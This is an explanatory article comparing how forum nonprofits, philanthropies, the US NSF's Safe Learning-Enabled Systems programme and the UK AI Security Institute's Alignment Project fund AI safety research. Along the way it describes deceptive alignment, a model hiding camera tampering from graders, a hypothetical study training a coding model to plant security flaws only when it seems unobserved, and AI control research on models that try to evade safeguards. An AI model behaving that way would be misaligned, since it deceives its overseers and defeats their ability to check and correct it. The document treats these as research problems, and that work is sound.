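# Government and science-agency grants for AI safety research: the US National Science Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and Schmidt Sciences

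## Two ways of deciding which AI safety research gets paid for

AI safety research is technical work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals nobody intended. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. For years a good part of the field's agenda came from online forums and small nonprofits, and a few philanthropists paid for it.

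Since 2023, three larger institutions have started funding such research through open competitions, with universities holding most of the grants. They are the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025; and Schmidt Sciences, a private philanthropy funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The older route and the newer one select projects by very different procedures, and people in the field disagree, sometimes sharply, about which procedure finds the work that matters.

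### From a forum post to a grant

A forum-originated agenda is a research programme first set out on LessWrong, on the Alignment Forum or in a small nonprofit's reports, and usually funded by philanthropists. LessWrong is a public discussion site that grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Alignment Forum is its more selective offshoot. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer from about the end of 2025, newcomers to the Alignment Forum, even those with jobs in alignment, must win the trust of existing members, mostly by posting good alignment work on LessWrong.

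Nobody needs a university post at any stage of this process. It usually starts when someone posts a problem, often without a result. Others argue about it in the comments, propose solutions and find flaws in them, and after some months they settle on shared terms. If people are still interested, one or two of them ask a grantmaker for a salary to work on the problem, or a grantmaker who has been following the discussion approaches them.

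Three well-known agendas took roughly this course. Agent foundations, which MIRI laid out in a 2014 technical report, is an attempt to develop a mathematical theory of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. Its open questions include how such an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has not had time to work out. Researchers hope to define an aligned agent before anyone builds a powerful agent.

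Evan Hubinger and four co-authors introduced the idea of mesa-optimisation in a 2019 paper that also ran as a series of forum posts. They argued that training can produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained for. In the worst version, called deceptive alignment, the model recognises that it is in training and behaves well so that training doesn't change its objective.

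In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, another small nonprofit, posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a model to report the information it represents internally when the people grading its answers reward whatever looks true to them. Suppose a model monitors a room through a camera, and someone tampers with the camera so that the picture looks normal. The model may represent the tampering internally, but the graders see only the picture, so they would reward it for answering that nothing is wrong.

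Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants, totalling $1,557,000, that Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2025 for Timaeus, a small research nonprofit. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about how the geometry of a model's possible parameter settings affects what it learns. Its founders had argued on LessWrong in 2023 for applying the theory to alignment. The entry gives the grants' purpose as supporting operating expenses, and adds that Timaeus wants to understand how training data and architecture determine the way a model generalises, which could prove useful for alignment. It lists no milestones or reviewers, so in effect the grants keep Timaeus running while it decides what to work on next.

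Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 and has since sped up its decisions. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute went through twelve days after the first conversation. A researcher with an odd idea therefore has to persuade two people, which is a low barrier if both are well informed but makes the process rather fragile if they share a blind spot.

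Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (such as training programmes) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists Coefficient Giving alongside the other large philanthropic funders.

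| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

These figures are best guesses, and some money may appear in two rows, but the order of magnitude is clear enough. The bulletin's figure of $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher than the organisation's own $351 million, and the bulletin's Longview forecast doubles a half-year figure.

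A much smaller, older estimate still circulates. Transformer, a magazine whose main funder is Coefficient Giving itself, estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy had put around $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That is about 7% of the $168 million for the same year, because the larger total also includes security, fieldbuilding and other technical work. Any comparison between a government programme and "philanthropic spending on AI safety" therefore depends on which total is used. The $12 million figure is also two years old and predates the recent growth.

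### The academic route

A science agency, by contrast, starts by publishing a call for proposals (the NSF's word is "solicitation"), which states what research the agency will pay for, who may apply and how it will judge applications. A researcher at an eligible institution writes a proposal with a plan and a budget, and the institution submits it because it will hold the money and answer for it. Outside experts then rate the proposal against the published criteria. The funder's staff choose among the well-rated proposals, and the winners send in reports while the grant runs. The process commonly takes months.

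The two routes share people and money. Coefficient Giving also runs calls of its own and funds professors, among them the two in University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, and under its old name it helped pay for the NSF's programme. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, lists both Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among its main backers in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). So the contrast lies in how a decision gets made, and four questions bring it out for any funder:

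1. Who may apply? A rule that only universities can hold a grant shuts out an independent researcher whose whole record is on LessWrong, however good the record.
2. What is in scope, and what is out? A forum has no boundary except its readers' patience. A call has to draw one in advance, and the wording decides whether a problem like deceptive alignment is eligible, central or simply missing.
3. Who judges? The judges could be professors of machine learning, the funder's own staff, or people who have worked on alignment for years. They may rank the same pile of proposals quite differently.
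4. What counts as success? A funder can ask for papers, software, a theorem, a measured reduction in some failure, or just a better understanding of a problem that stays unsolved.

### The case for it

Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, has made the bluntest case for recruiting large numbers of researchers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave academic machine learning researchers a list of problems in four areas: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering AI systems, and reducing the dangers of deployment. In a commentary for readers already worried about advanced AI, Hendrycks explained the strategy. He argued that the problems need thousands of researchers and that over a third of the machine learning community should be working on them. He thought effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the early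 funding, was far too small to supply that many. He also thought that agendas concerned only with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability in every area, would never recruit them. The paper therefore avoids the term "AGI" and barely hints at human extinction.

The omission of existential risk was deliberate. Hendrycks and a co-author later covered many of the same problems for forum readers, this time including existential risk, and remarked that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to it. One of these problems is adversarial robustness, the ability of a model to withstand inputs designed to fool it. To an academic reader this is a familiar topic with obvious uses. To Hendrycks it also matters because developers use one model as a stand-in for human judgement when training another, and a strong enough learner will find and exploit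 the stand-in's mistakes. The experiment might be identical under either description, but much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether researchers who have only ever heard the academic description will choose the experiments that matter for Hendrycks's concern.

Researchers do appear to have moved into safety work. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The count excludes robustness work on narrow systems, which has its own category. But the classifier read only titles and abstracts, so it would have trouble telling a new line of research from an old one whose abstract had been reworded to mention safety.

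Peer criticism is the other main attraction. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual academic venues. According to Transformer, they answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. One reply to Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023) warned that people can easily mistake a forum post for progress when reviewers would quickly have shown that it duplicated work its author had never heard of. Researchers in natural language processing similarly complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep rediscovering existing methods. Forum comments do not reliably catch such duplication. A participant in *Review AI alignment posts* thought typical commenters knew too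 little about machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper.

The limited evidence on rigour points to weaknesses in both alignment research and mainstream academic standards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for an independent replication, outside audit or external test of the main claim, and found none. Because one person coded only ten papers, this shows little more than that such checks are uncommon. Navaie does not think mainstream academic habits would fix the problem, because machine learning rewards good average performance, whereas safety claims are about rare failures, possibly by a system that behaves well because it is being tested. Navaie cites Hubinger's work on deceptive alignment here, so at least one idea that originated on a forum now shapes an academic's view of what academic standards lack.

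Peer review also gives research legitimacy with governments. *Against EA community received wisdom*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, points out that officials cannot evaluate every technical field themselves, and that governments have chosen to rely on peer review. This may be the most practical argument for peer review. A ministry that wants to act on a finding about deceptive models can more easily cite a journal than a comment thread, even if the work in the thread is better.

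### The case against it

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) says he thinks the field rewards the wrong thing. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends some months on eliciting latent knowledge and gets nowhere. Either she correctly recognises this and leaves, or her funders see that she has no results and drop her. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. If this happens across the field, most people end up working on tractable problems, whether or not those are the problems that matter.

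Wentworth mainly blames the effective altruism recruiting pipeline, and Alice and Bob enter through the field's own training programmes and small grants, but an academic panel scoring proposals for feasibility would also favour Bob. The bias toward measurable work seems to affect any funder who needs some sign that their money is doing something. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covered a year of Alignment Forum posts as well as papers, yet acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems" despite trying to do otherwise. The history of language models offers a decent reply to Wentworth's argument, since critics long dismissed scaling them up as surface pattern-matching that avoided the real problem of intelligence, and it turned out to be the way forward.

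Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, goes further and argues in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough to hold back a system until someone solves it. Solving such a problem therefore brings advanced AI closer and leaves less time for obscure problems that would never have stopped anyone. If Dai is right, a public call will almost inevitably favour the less valuable work, because officials have to understand a problem before they can write it into the call. The argument assumes that leaders would wait, which commercial pressure makes doubtful. Expert reviewers may also recognise problems that a minister would not, so a well-chosen panel could still fund some work on less legible problems.

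Some researchers complain that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described colleagues who expect AGI within two years and see no point in spending time on writing. Grant review is even worse for them because it delays the start of the research itself.

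The last criticism is that academics will relabel ordinary machine learning as safety research to get funding. In a discussion under *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, one participant made the milder argument that alignment needs focused attention and that people who are really trying to do something else will seldom help with its core problems. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. This is consistent with researchers carrying over habits from benchmark work, but doesn't prove it, since a good study of deception might also use an automated metric. To settle the question, someone would have to read the funded projects one by one and judge whether they would have been any different if the call for proposals hadn't mentioned safety.

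Some people would rather improve peer review than choose between it and the forums. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, announced a peer-reviewed journal that will begin with theoretical and conceptual work. Such work deserves more scrutiny than a blog post gets, but machine learning conferences are unlikely to accept it because it doesn't improve benchmark scores. *An alignment journal features and policies* tentatively proposes paying roughly $500 to $2,000 for each review, with extra for speed, and having a reviewer write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. Philanthropists will fund the journal, and its first advisers include Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist.

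## The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

In February 2023 the NSF opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) competition. A learning-enabled system is the agency's term for anything with machine-learning components, from a self-driving car to a language model. According to Federal News Network, the programme aimed to apply to software the safety principles engineers had learned from building bridges and aeroplanes. Michael Littman, an NSF division director, wanted to know how software could stay safe while it kept adapting to new data.

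In its 2023 solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about nine awards a year. Foundation Projects could receive up to $800,000 over at most three years, and Synergy Projects could receive between $800,001 and $1.5 million over at most four. The NSF expected to make up to five Foundation and four Synergy awards at each of two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. That many awards at the maximum sizes would total $10 million a year.

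### Who could apply, and who decided

The programme accepted applications only from US universities and colleges and from US non-profits tied to research or education, including independent research laboratories. A non-profit like the Alignment Research Center could therefore plausibly have qualified. An independent researcher could not apply alone, and neither could a company or anyone based abroad.

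Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which funded much of the forum-originated work, recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF to pass on to research projects. This was a quarter of the programme's planned money. The NSF alone made the award decisions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, could observe the review and read the proposals and the reviews, with reviewers' names removed. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

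The NSF assesses proposals through a process it calls merit review. A programme officer, who is a scientist or engineer on the agency's staff, usually picks three to ten outside experts to review each proposal. Applicants may suggest reviewers or name people they would rather avoid. The officer weighs the experts' advice and makes a recommendation to a division director, ideally within six months of the deadline. The process draws on more opinions than Coefficient Giving's two-person approval, though the outcome still depends heavily on which experts the officer picks.

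### What the NSF meant by safety

The NSF wanted developers to prevent "undesirable system behaviors" in deployment. Some are obvious, such as crashes and wrong predictions, but others are silent. The agency's two examples of silent failures were a system reporting unjustified confidence about data unlike anything it was trained on and a system "competently achieving unintended objectives".

The second example is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training but diverges from the intended one elsewhere. A delivery robot trained only in buildings with the post room at the end of the corridor, for instance, may learn to go to the end of the corridor, and nobody will notice until it enters a building with the post room elsewhere. Such a change between training and use is called a distribution shift. A fixed set of test cases won't reveal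 the problem if every case resembles the training data.

Each proposal therefore needed four separately labelled sections:

1. **Components.** Applicants described the learned parts of the system and explained why they suited it.
2. **Rationale.** Applicants stated in plain language what safety meant for the whole system, either mathematically, with error bounds, or on an empirical basis. They also explained why that property was critical.
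3. **Safety Plan.** Applicants listed the assumptions about the environment under which the property would hold, and offered an at least partly automated or interactive way of establishing how far the system had it.
4. **Validation.** Applicants planned simulations, prototypes and tests on actual systems, which could be small-scale. A Synergy Project had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

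The NSF returned a proposal without review if any of the four required sections was missing. Reviewers judged proposals on the content of those sections and on the two criteria that apply to every NSF proposal: intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society).

"End-to-end" is the demanding part of the Rationale. A pedestrian detector with excellent accuracy isn't enough, because the property has to concern the car. In control engineering such a property often takes roughly this form:

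P(the system stays within S until time T, given an environment in E) ≥ 1 − δ

Here S is the set of safe states, E is the set of environments the designers have assumed, and δ is the probability of failure they will tolerate. For the car, S might exclude every state in which it hits someone, and E might include only daylight driving on dry roads. If it starts to snow, the guarantee no longer holds. The NSF therefore also wanted methods for monitoring a system in use and detecting conditions nobody had planned for. It would consider the programme a success if developers could explain informally why a system was safe to deploy in an unpredictable environment and support that explanation with rigorous evidence.

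The agency ruled out projects that applied existing machine learning without addressing safety, and projects whose safety gains came mainly from better scores on standard measures such as accuracy. It also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, which excluded much academic work on adversarial robustness, one of the problems on Hendrycks's list.

Hendrycks announced the programme in the forum post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, which says it followed a year of negotiation. The post described the accuracy rule as a way to keep out research with large side benefits for AI capabilities. One commenter disagreed, and their reading of the rule seems more accurate. The rule disqualifies a project that makes a system safer only by making it more competent, but it doesn't disqualify a project that improves a model's awareness of its own situation, or an interpretability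 tool that turns out to be more useful for building stronger models than for checking them.

Another commenter noted that $20 million was roughly what the world spent on AI safety in 2020, which was estimated at $10 million to $50 million. The comparison slightly overstates the NSF's contribution, because its money was spread over two years. In earlier forum discussions of the agency's plans, some participants hoped NSF grants would make the field respectable, while others feared they would lead to many papers that missed the point.

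The programme's text gave alignment researchers some openings. Besides the phrase about unintended objectives, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* highlighted the NSF's invitation to study "the internal logic of learned models" for unexpected behaviour that external tests would miss. The NSF's definition of learning-enabled systems also included general-purpose models that others later adapt. But most of the text is about withstanding and detecting hazards, the first two of the four areas in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and only a few words are about steering a system towards the right goal.

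### A robot dog under the four headings

Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, of the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory, won a Foundation award in the first round. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes the project in enough detail to compare it with the four headings.

The main test system is a four-legged robot on a search-and-rescue task. Its components have to perceive and predict what is around it, map the terrain and plan a route, adapt to uncertain ground, and control its legs.

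For the Rationale, Matni gave "end-to-end" an unusual meaning. Matni and Pappas applied it to the robot's whole life, from design through deployment and back to design, whereas others might use it for a guarantee on the whole robot rather than its parts. The NSF funded Matni and Pappas, so its reviewers evidently did not insist on a single meaning.

The Safety Plan has two phases. Before deployment, the researchers deal with "known unknowns", hazards they can foresee. They randomly vary the training environments, or search for the worst conditions they expect and train the robot to cope with them. They also want a theory of which data matter most for safety, since one slip on a patch of oil may teach the robot more than hours of walking on flat ground. Once deployed, the robot has to recognise when it meets something outside its training, then balance staying safe against learning more about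 the new hazard. The researchers use what it records in the next round of design.

For Validation, the researchers planned to run the robot over unpredictable terrain and in changing weather, and Matni also hoped to test the methods outdoors on small drones. By February 2025 Matni had a result to present on the first phase, which the programme of the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists as "Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Controlling an Unknown System". The title means that training across randomly varied environments can produce a good controller without too much data from the real system.

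The method relies on failures being survivable. Matni told Mallon he was "okay with losing a few robots" because each loss supplies data for the next design. Accepting such losses is reasonable with a robot on a test field, but much less so with a system whose first serious failure could be a disaster.

### Would a proposal on deceptive alignment have passed?

The following proposal is hypothetical, and the verdicts on it are analysis, not NSF policy. Suppose a university group wants to study deceptive alignment. The group will train a coding model to write sound code when it appears to be under test and to insert security flaws when it appears to be in real use. It will then build a detector meant to catch this behaviour from the model's internal activity.

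Components would give no trouble, since both the coding model and the detector are learned. The Rationale is also easy to write. The safety property could be that the model plants flaws in real use at most slightly more often than in testing:

p(use) ≤ p(test) + ε

The Safety Plan is much harder. Normally, if a model passes n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.1% after 3,000 tests. But this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a deceptive model may behave differently in real use if it can tell the two apart. Another 3,000 clean tests wouldn't solve this problem. The group would have to assume something else, perhaps that the model cannot recognise real use without leaving a trace that the detector can read. That assumption is about the model's internals rather than its environment, and the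 group would have little evidence for it beyond its own experiments.

The group could validate the detector because it knows which models it has trained to deceive. It could count how many of those models the detector flags and how often the detector raises a false alarm. But nobody could guarantee that deception that arose on its own would look the same inside the model.

The ban on work against adversaries probably wouldn't disqualify the proposal. It most naturally refers to outside attackers, although a strict reviewer might count a deceptive model as an adversary too. The risk would be greater for research on AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to get around them.

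So the group would have had a fair chance, provided the panel accepted empirical evidence that rests on a large assumption. A purely conceptual project on the same worry would have had almost no chance. MIRI's agent foundations programme has no learning-enabled system to test, so it could not have honestly completed a proposal's Validation section. Alice's proposal, in Wentworth's story, would have been rejected before any expert read it.

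### The first awards

The NSF awarded a total of $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round, an average of just under $1 million each. The table sorts them by main topic, based on the agency's one-paragraph summaries.

| Main topic | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems | 5 | Princeton; Illinois and South Carolina; Pennsylvania and Berkeley; Virginia; Nebraska and Augusta |
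| Safe reinforcement learning | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |
| Power systems | 1 | Virginia Tech and Berkeley |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin |

Most of these projects address familiar problems in control engineering. The Virginia team generates rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software may fail, then improves the software to prevent the same failures. The Michigan group works on a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which the system learns the whole spread of possible outcomes. A system that learns only the average outcome can look safe while running a small risk of catastrophe.

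The two generative AI projects come closest to the forums' concerns. Harvard's team sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended in both the near and the long term. The UCLA and Illinois team wanted algorithms to assess and enforce safety constraints on a model's output, and its stated aims included alignment with human values. None of the 11 summaries mentions deception or looking inside a model, although the NSF had explicitly invited work on looking inside models.

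### The second round and the results so far

Awards from the January 2024 deadline are harder to count. CPS-VO, an online hub for researchers who combine software with physical machinery, lists two SLES awards that run from October 2024 to September 2027. One funds Tianyi Zhang at Purdue to test autonomous-vehicle software in near-collisions and repair it. The other funds Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech to combine controllers that use an explicit model of their surroundings with controllers that learn without one.

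In February 2025, 21 SLES investigators gave short talks at the Pennsylvania workshop. Nine of the talks, including the one on the Purdue project, don't match any project in the 2023 list and probably come from the second round. Judging by the titles of these nine, the programme seems to have moved slightly towards alignment. Daniel Brown of Utah spoke on guarantees for systems that learn what reward to pursue, Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State on aligning an agent's norms with people's, and Han Zhao of Illinois on locating and editing information inside a model.

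The programme's varied published results include a proof, presented by Hanlin Zhang of Harvard, that strong watermarking is impossible. This means that no hidden mark in AI-generated content can survive every determined attempt to remove it. The proof concerns attackers, although the programme excluded work on securing systems against them.

The Nebraska and Augusta team is developing formal verification, an approach that Schmidt Sciences leaves out of its own programme. Formal verification proves that a system satisfies a stated property. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (Xiang, 2025) reports progress on compressing neural networks and on replacing them with combinations of small ones, which are easier to verify. This may well suit a vehicle controller, but it is a less promising route to guarantees about a large language model,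 whose abilities depend partly on its size.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of the workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, acknowledges that formal verification scales badly and that strong bounds on language models are difficult to achieve in practice. Statistical guarantees are more feasible, but they can miss rare events and tend to fail under distribution shift. Most SLES investigators came from control theory, formal methods or the study of cyber-physical systems, so the organisers also invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language models. The participants proposed a broader agenda that covered interpretability, AI agents and models that reason at length. The workshop also had a working group on attacks and defences, which the NSF had excluded two years earlier.

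The investigators' backgrounds lend some support to the worry that academics would bring their existing research into the programme. But the money may still have changed what they worked on, since a control theorist may have taken on a harder safety question to satisfy the four headings.

### After the programme closed

The NSF has since archived the call for proposals, and its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page lists no successor. In July 2025 the White House asked for research on interpretability, control and robustness. Two later NSF awards touch on these subjects, but neither is good evidence that the NSF was responding to the White House's request.

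A $250,000 NSF grant to the National Academy of Sciences, *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, runs from September 2025 to August 2026. It pays for planning research on security, which SLES had left out. Ziyu Yao, a computer scientist at George Mason University who had attended the 2025 workshop, will receive a CAREER award of $674,100 over five years for interpretability work on language models, according to the university's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026). CAREER awards are the NSF's standing grants for early-career faculty in all fields, so Yao's did not require a dedicated safety programme.

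## The UK AI Security Institute's grant schemes and the Alignment Project

AISI funds outside research, as the NSF does, but it also employs its own researchers, including teams that work on alignment and AI control. Over three grant schemes, its staff took a growing part in shaping and choosing the projects.

### Two smaller schemes

AISI announced the first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. It offered up to £200,000 for research on protecting the institutions and infrastructure that are starting to use AI, such as hospitals, banks and transport. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the review of more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, which an expert panel assessed before AISI chose the final 20.

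Universities lead or co-lead 17 of the 20 projects. The other three are led by the Alan Turing Institute, the company Newton's Tree, and a partnership between the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and the firm Emlyn Square. One project at Nottingham is about how to investigate and learn from AI incidents, and one at Ulster is about AI agents in judicial decisions. Very few of the projects resemble research agendas that began on online forums. The closest is probably "AI and Hard Choices" at Oxford, led by Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has long argued that one option can be neither better nor worse than another, nor equally good. A system that has to rank all its options on one scale cannot represent such a choice.

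The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and non-profits in any country. According to AISI's *Grants* page, the fund covered subjects such as cyber-attacks, misuse and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and applicants had to propose work that would not happen without the money. Applicants sent a short expression of interest, and an AISI researcher then spent about two weeks helping each shortlisted applicant improve the full proposal. AISI used much the same procedure for its third and largest scheme.

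### What the Alignment Project would fund

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) lists its first partners, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Grants usually ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so the usual maximum was five times that of the earlier schemes.

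Projects had to address one of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, which is the problem of AI control, or how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. The NSF had excluded work on adversaries, which left it unclear whether control research was eligible, whereas AISI made control one of its two questions. The hypothetical proposal on deceptive alignment would have fitted either question.

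AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) set out five criteria, and an application had to pass all of them:

1. **Relevance.** The project addresses a well-defined problem within the programme's aims.
2. **Feasibility.** It has clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, and a realistic timeline and budget.
3. **Innovation.** It goes beyond small improvements to existing work.
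4. **Actionability.** It produces tangible outputs and has some route to being used.
5. **Team.** The applicants have the expertise and resources to deliver it.

AISI had no preference between theory and experiment, so a purely mathematical proposal would not have failed for lacking a system to test, as it would have under the NSF's rules. Someone like Wentworth's Alice, whose months of work led nowhere, would still have had difficulty with the feasibility and actionability criteria, since she could not honestly have promised much in the 500 words applicants were allowed for listing what they would deliver and when.

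Universities, registered non-profits and companies in any country could apply. AISI said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that a lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, which ruled out most PhD students. It also welcomed independent researchers and said it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money, but it did not explain whether that organisation would have to employ them. Someone whose only record of work was on LessWrong might therefore have been able to apply, an option the NSF did not offer, but AISI warned career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of relevant work.

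The terms were much tighter than those of the operating grants Timaeus had received from Open Philanthropy. AISI paid monthly in arrears, after recipients reported on agreed milestones, and funders could ask for part of the money back if a project was never finished. Payment in arrears suits a university, which can cover salaries in the meantime, better than a two-person non-profit with no reserves. For-profit companies might receive venture capital instead of a grant.

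AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last 4 to 6 months, and that projects in the wider programme last 6 to 24 months. Applicants objected that the expected start, about two weeks after signing, left no time to hire anyone. AISI replied that they could include recruitment in their timelines.

### Who judged the proposals

For three or four weeks, a research sponsor from AISI advised each shortlisted applicant on scope, methods and budget. A panel then assessed the full proposals. AISI barred sponsors from this panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since they might favour proposals they had helped to write.

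However, the sponsors had already done much of the selecting when they reviewed the expressions of interest. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (AISI, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and 60 of those won funding. AISI's own people, judging short outlines, therefore rejected far more applicants than the independent panel did. This may have helped unusual alignment proposals, because the first readers knew the subject, but it also gave one research group's tastes a lot of influence.

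AISI's seven expert advisers were to guide the programme's direction and research focus. Most are academics, including the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Another adviser, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on AI control.

The guidance also allowed each co-funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI, which joined after the launch with $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process. The two statements are compatible because the rule permitted scoring but did not require it. OpenAI described its contribution as paying for more projects that experts had already vetted, in which case it increased the number of projects funded without changing their ranking. The rule matters more for partners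 such as Anthropic, which belonged to the coalition before the first application arrived and could have scored proposals. A company that builds frontier models has an interest in which criticisms of its methods get funded, so it would help if every co-funder said whether it had scored any proposals.

### Turning a forum problem into mathematics

The Alignment Project posted its research agenda on LessWrong and on its own site. The agenda is divided by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and AISI advised readers to go straight to their own field. For economists, AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* describes alignment as a search for incentives that lead strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria. Hendrycks had recruited academics by leaving existential risk out of the problem list. AISI instead said openly that it was worried about systems that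 might attempt dangerous actions, and it adapted the form of its questions to each discipline.

The problem of obfuscated arguments, a good example, arises in debate, Bob's subject in Wentworth's story. Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight, which means judging AI work that people cannot reliably check unaided. Training rewards whichever system convinces the human judge. The hope is that honesty has an advantage, because an honest system can defeat a false argument by refuting any one of its steps.

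In a 2020 forum post, the researcher Beth Barnes described how debate can fail. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument that depends on all 100 of its steps, and one step is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but any step it challenges has a 99% chance of being true, so it will usually lose. The judge can't simply accept the complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument of the same length.

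In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague proposed prover-estimator debate as a way around this. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into steps, and the other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true instead of offering a counterargument. The prover must then choose a step whose probability it disputes. The estimator can rate each of the 100 steps as 99% likely and still give the conclusion a much lower probability, without finding the error. If a dishonest prover can't locate the error either, it has no good way to show that any of these estimates is wrong.

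The difficulty is that the same caution can sink a true argument. If the steps are independent and each is 99% likely, the probability that all 100 are true is only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Lowering the probability of each step by one percentage point has turned a certain conclusion into one that is probably false. The theorem behind the method therefore assumes that the argument is stable: small changes in the probabilities of the steps barely affect the conclusion. An argument might be stable if several independent pieces of evidence support the same claim.

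The Alignment Project made these difficulties into questions for complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires. One was whether a new protocol could bring back counterarguments without bringing back obfuscated ones. Another concerned the proof that a good enough estimator exists, which uses an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. AISI thought exponential growth was probably unavoidable and asked for a proof or a counterexample. It also asked how to tell whether several pieces of evidence from an AI are independent or come from the same source. A theorist could settle the question about running time without following debates about AI safety or having an opinion on when superintelligence will arrive.

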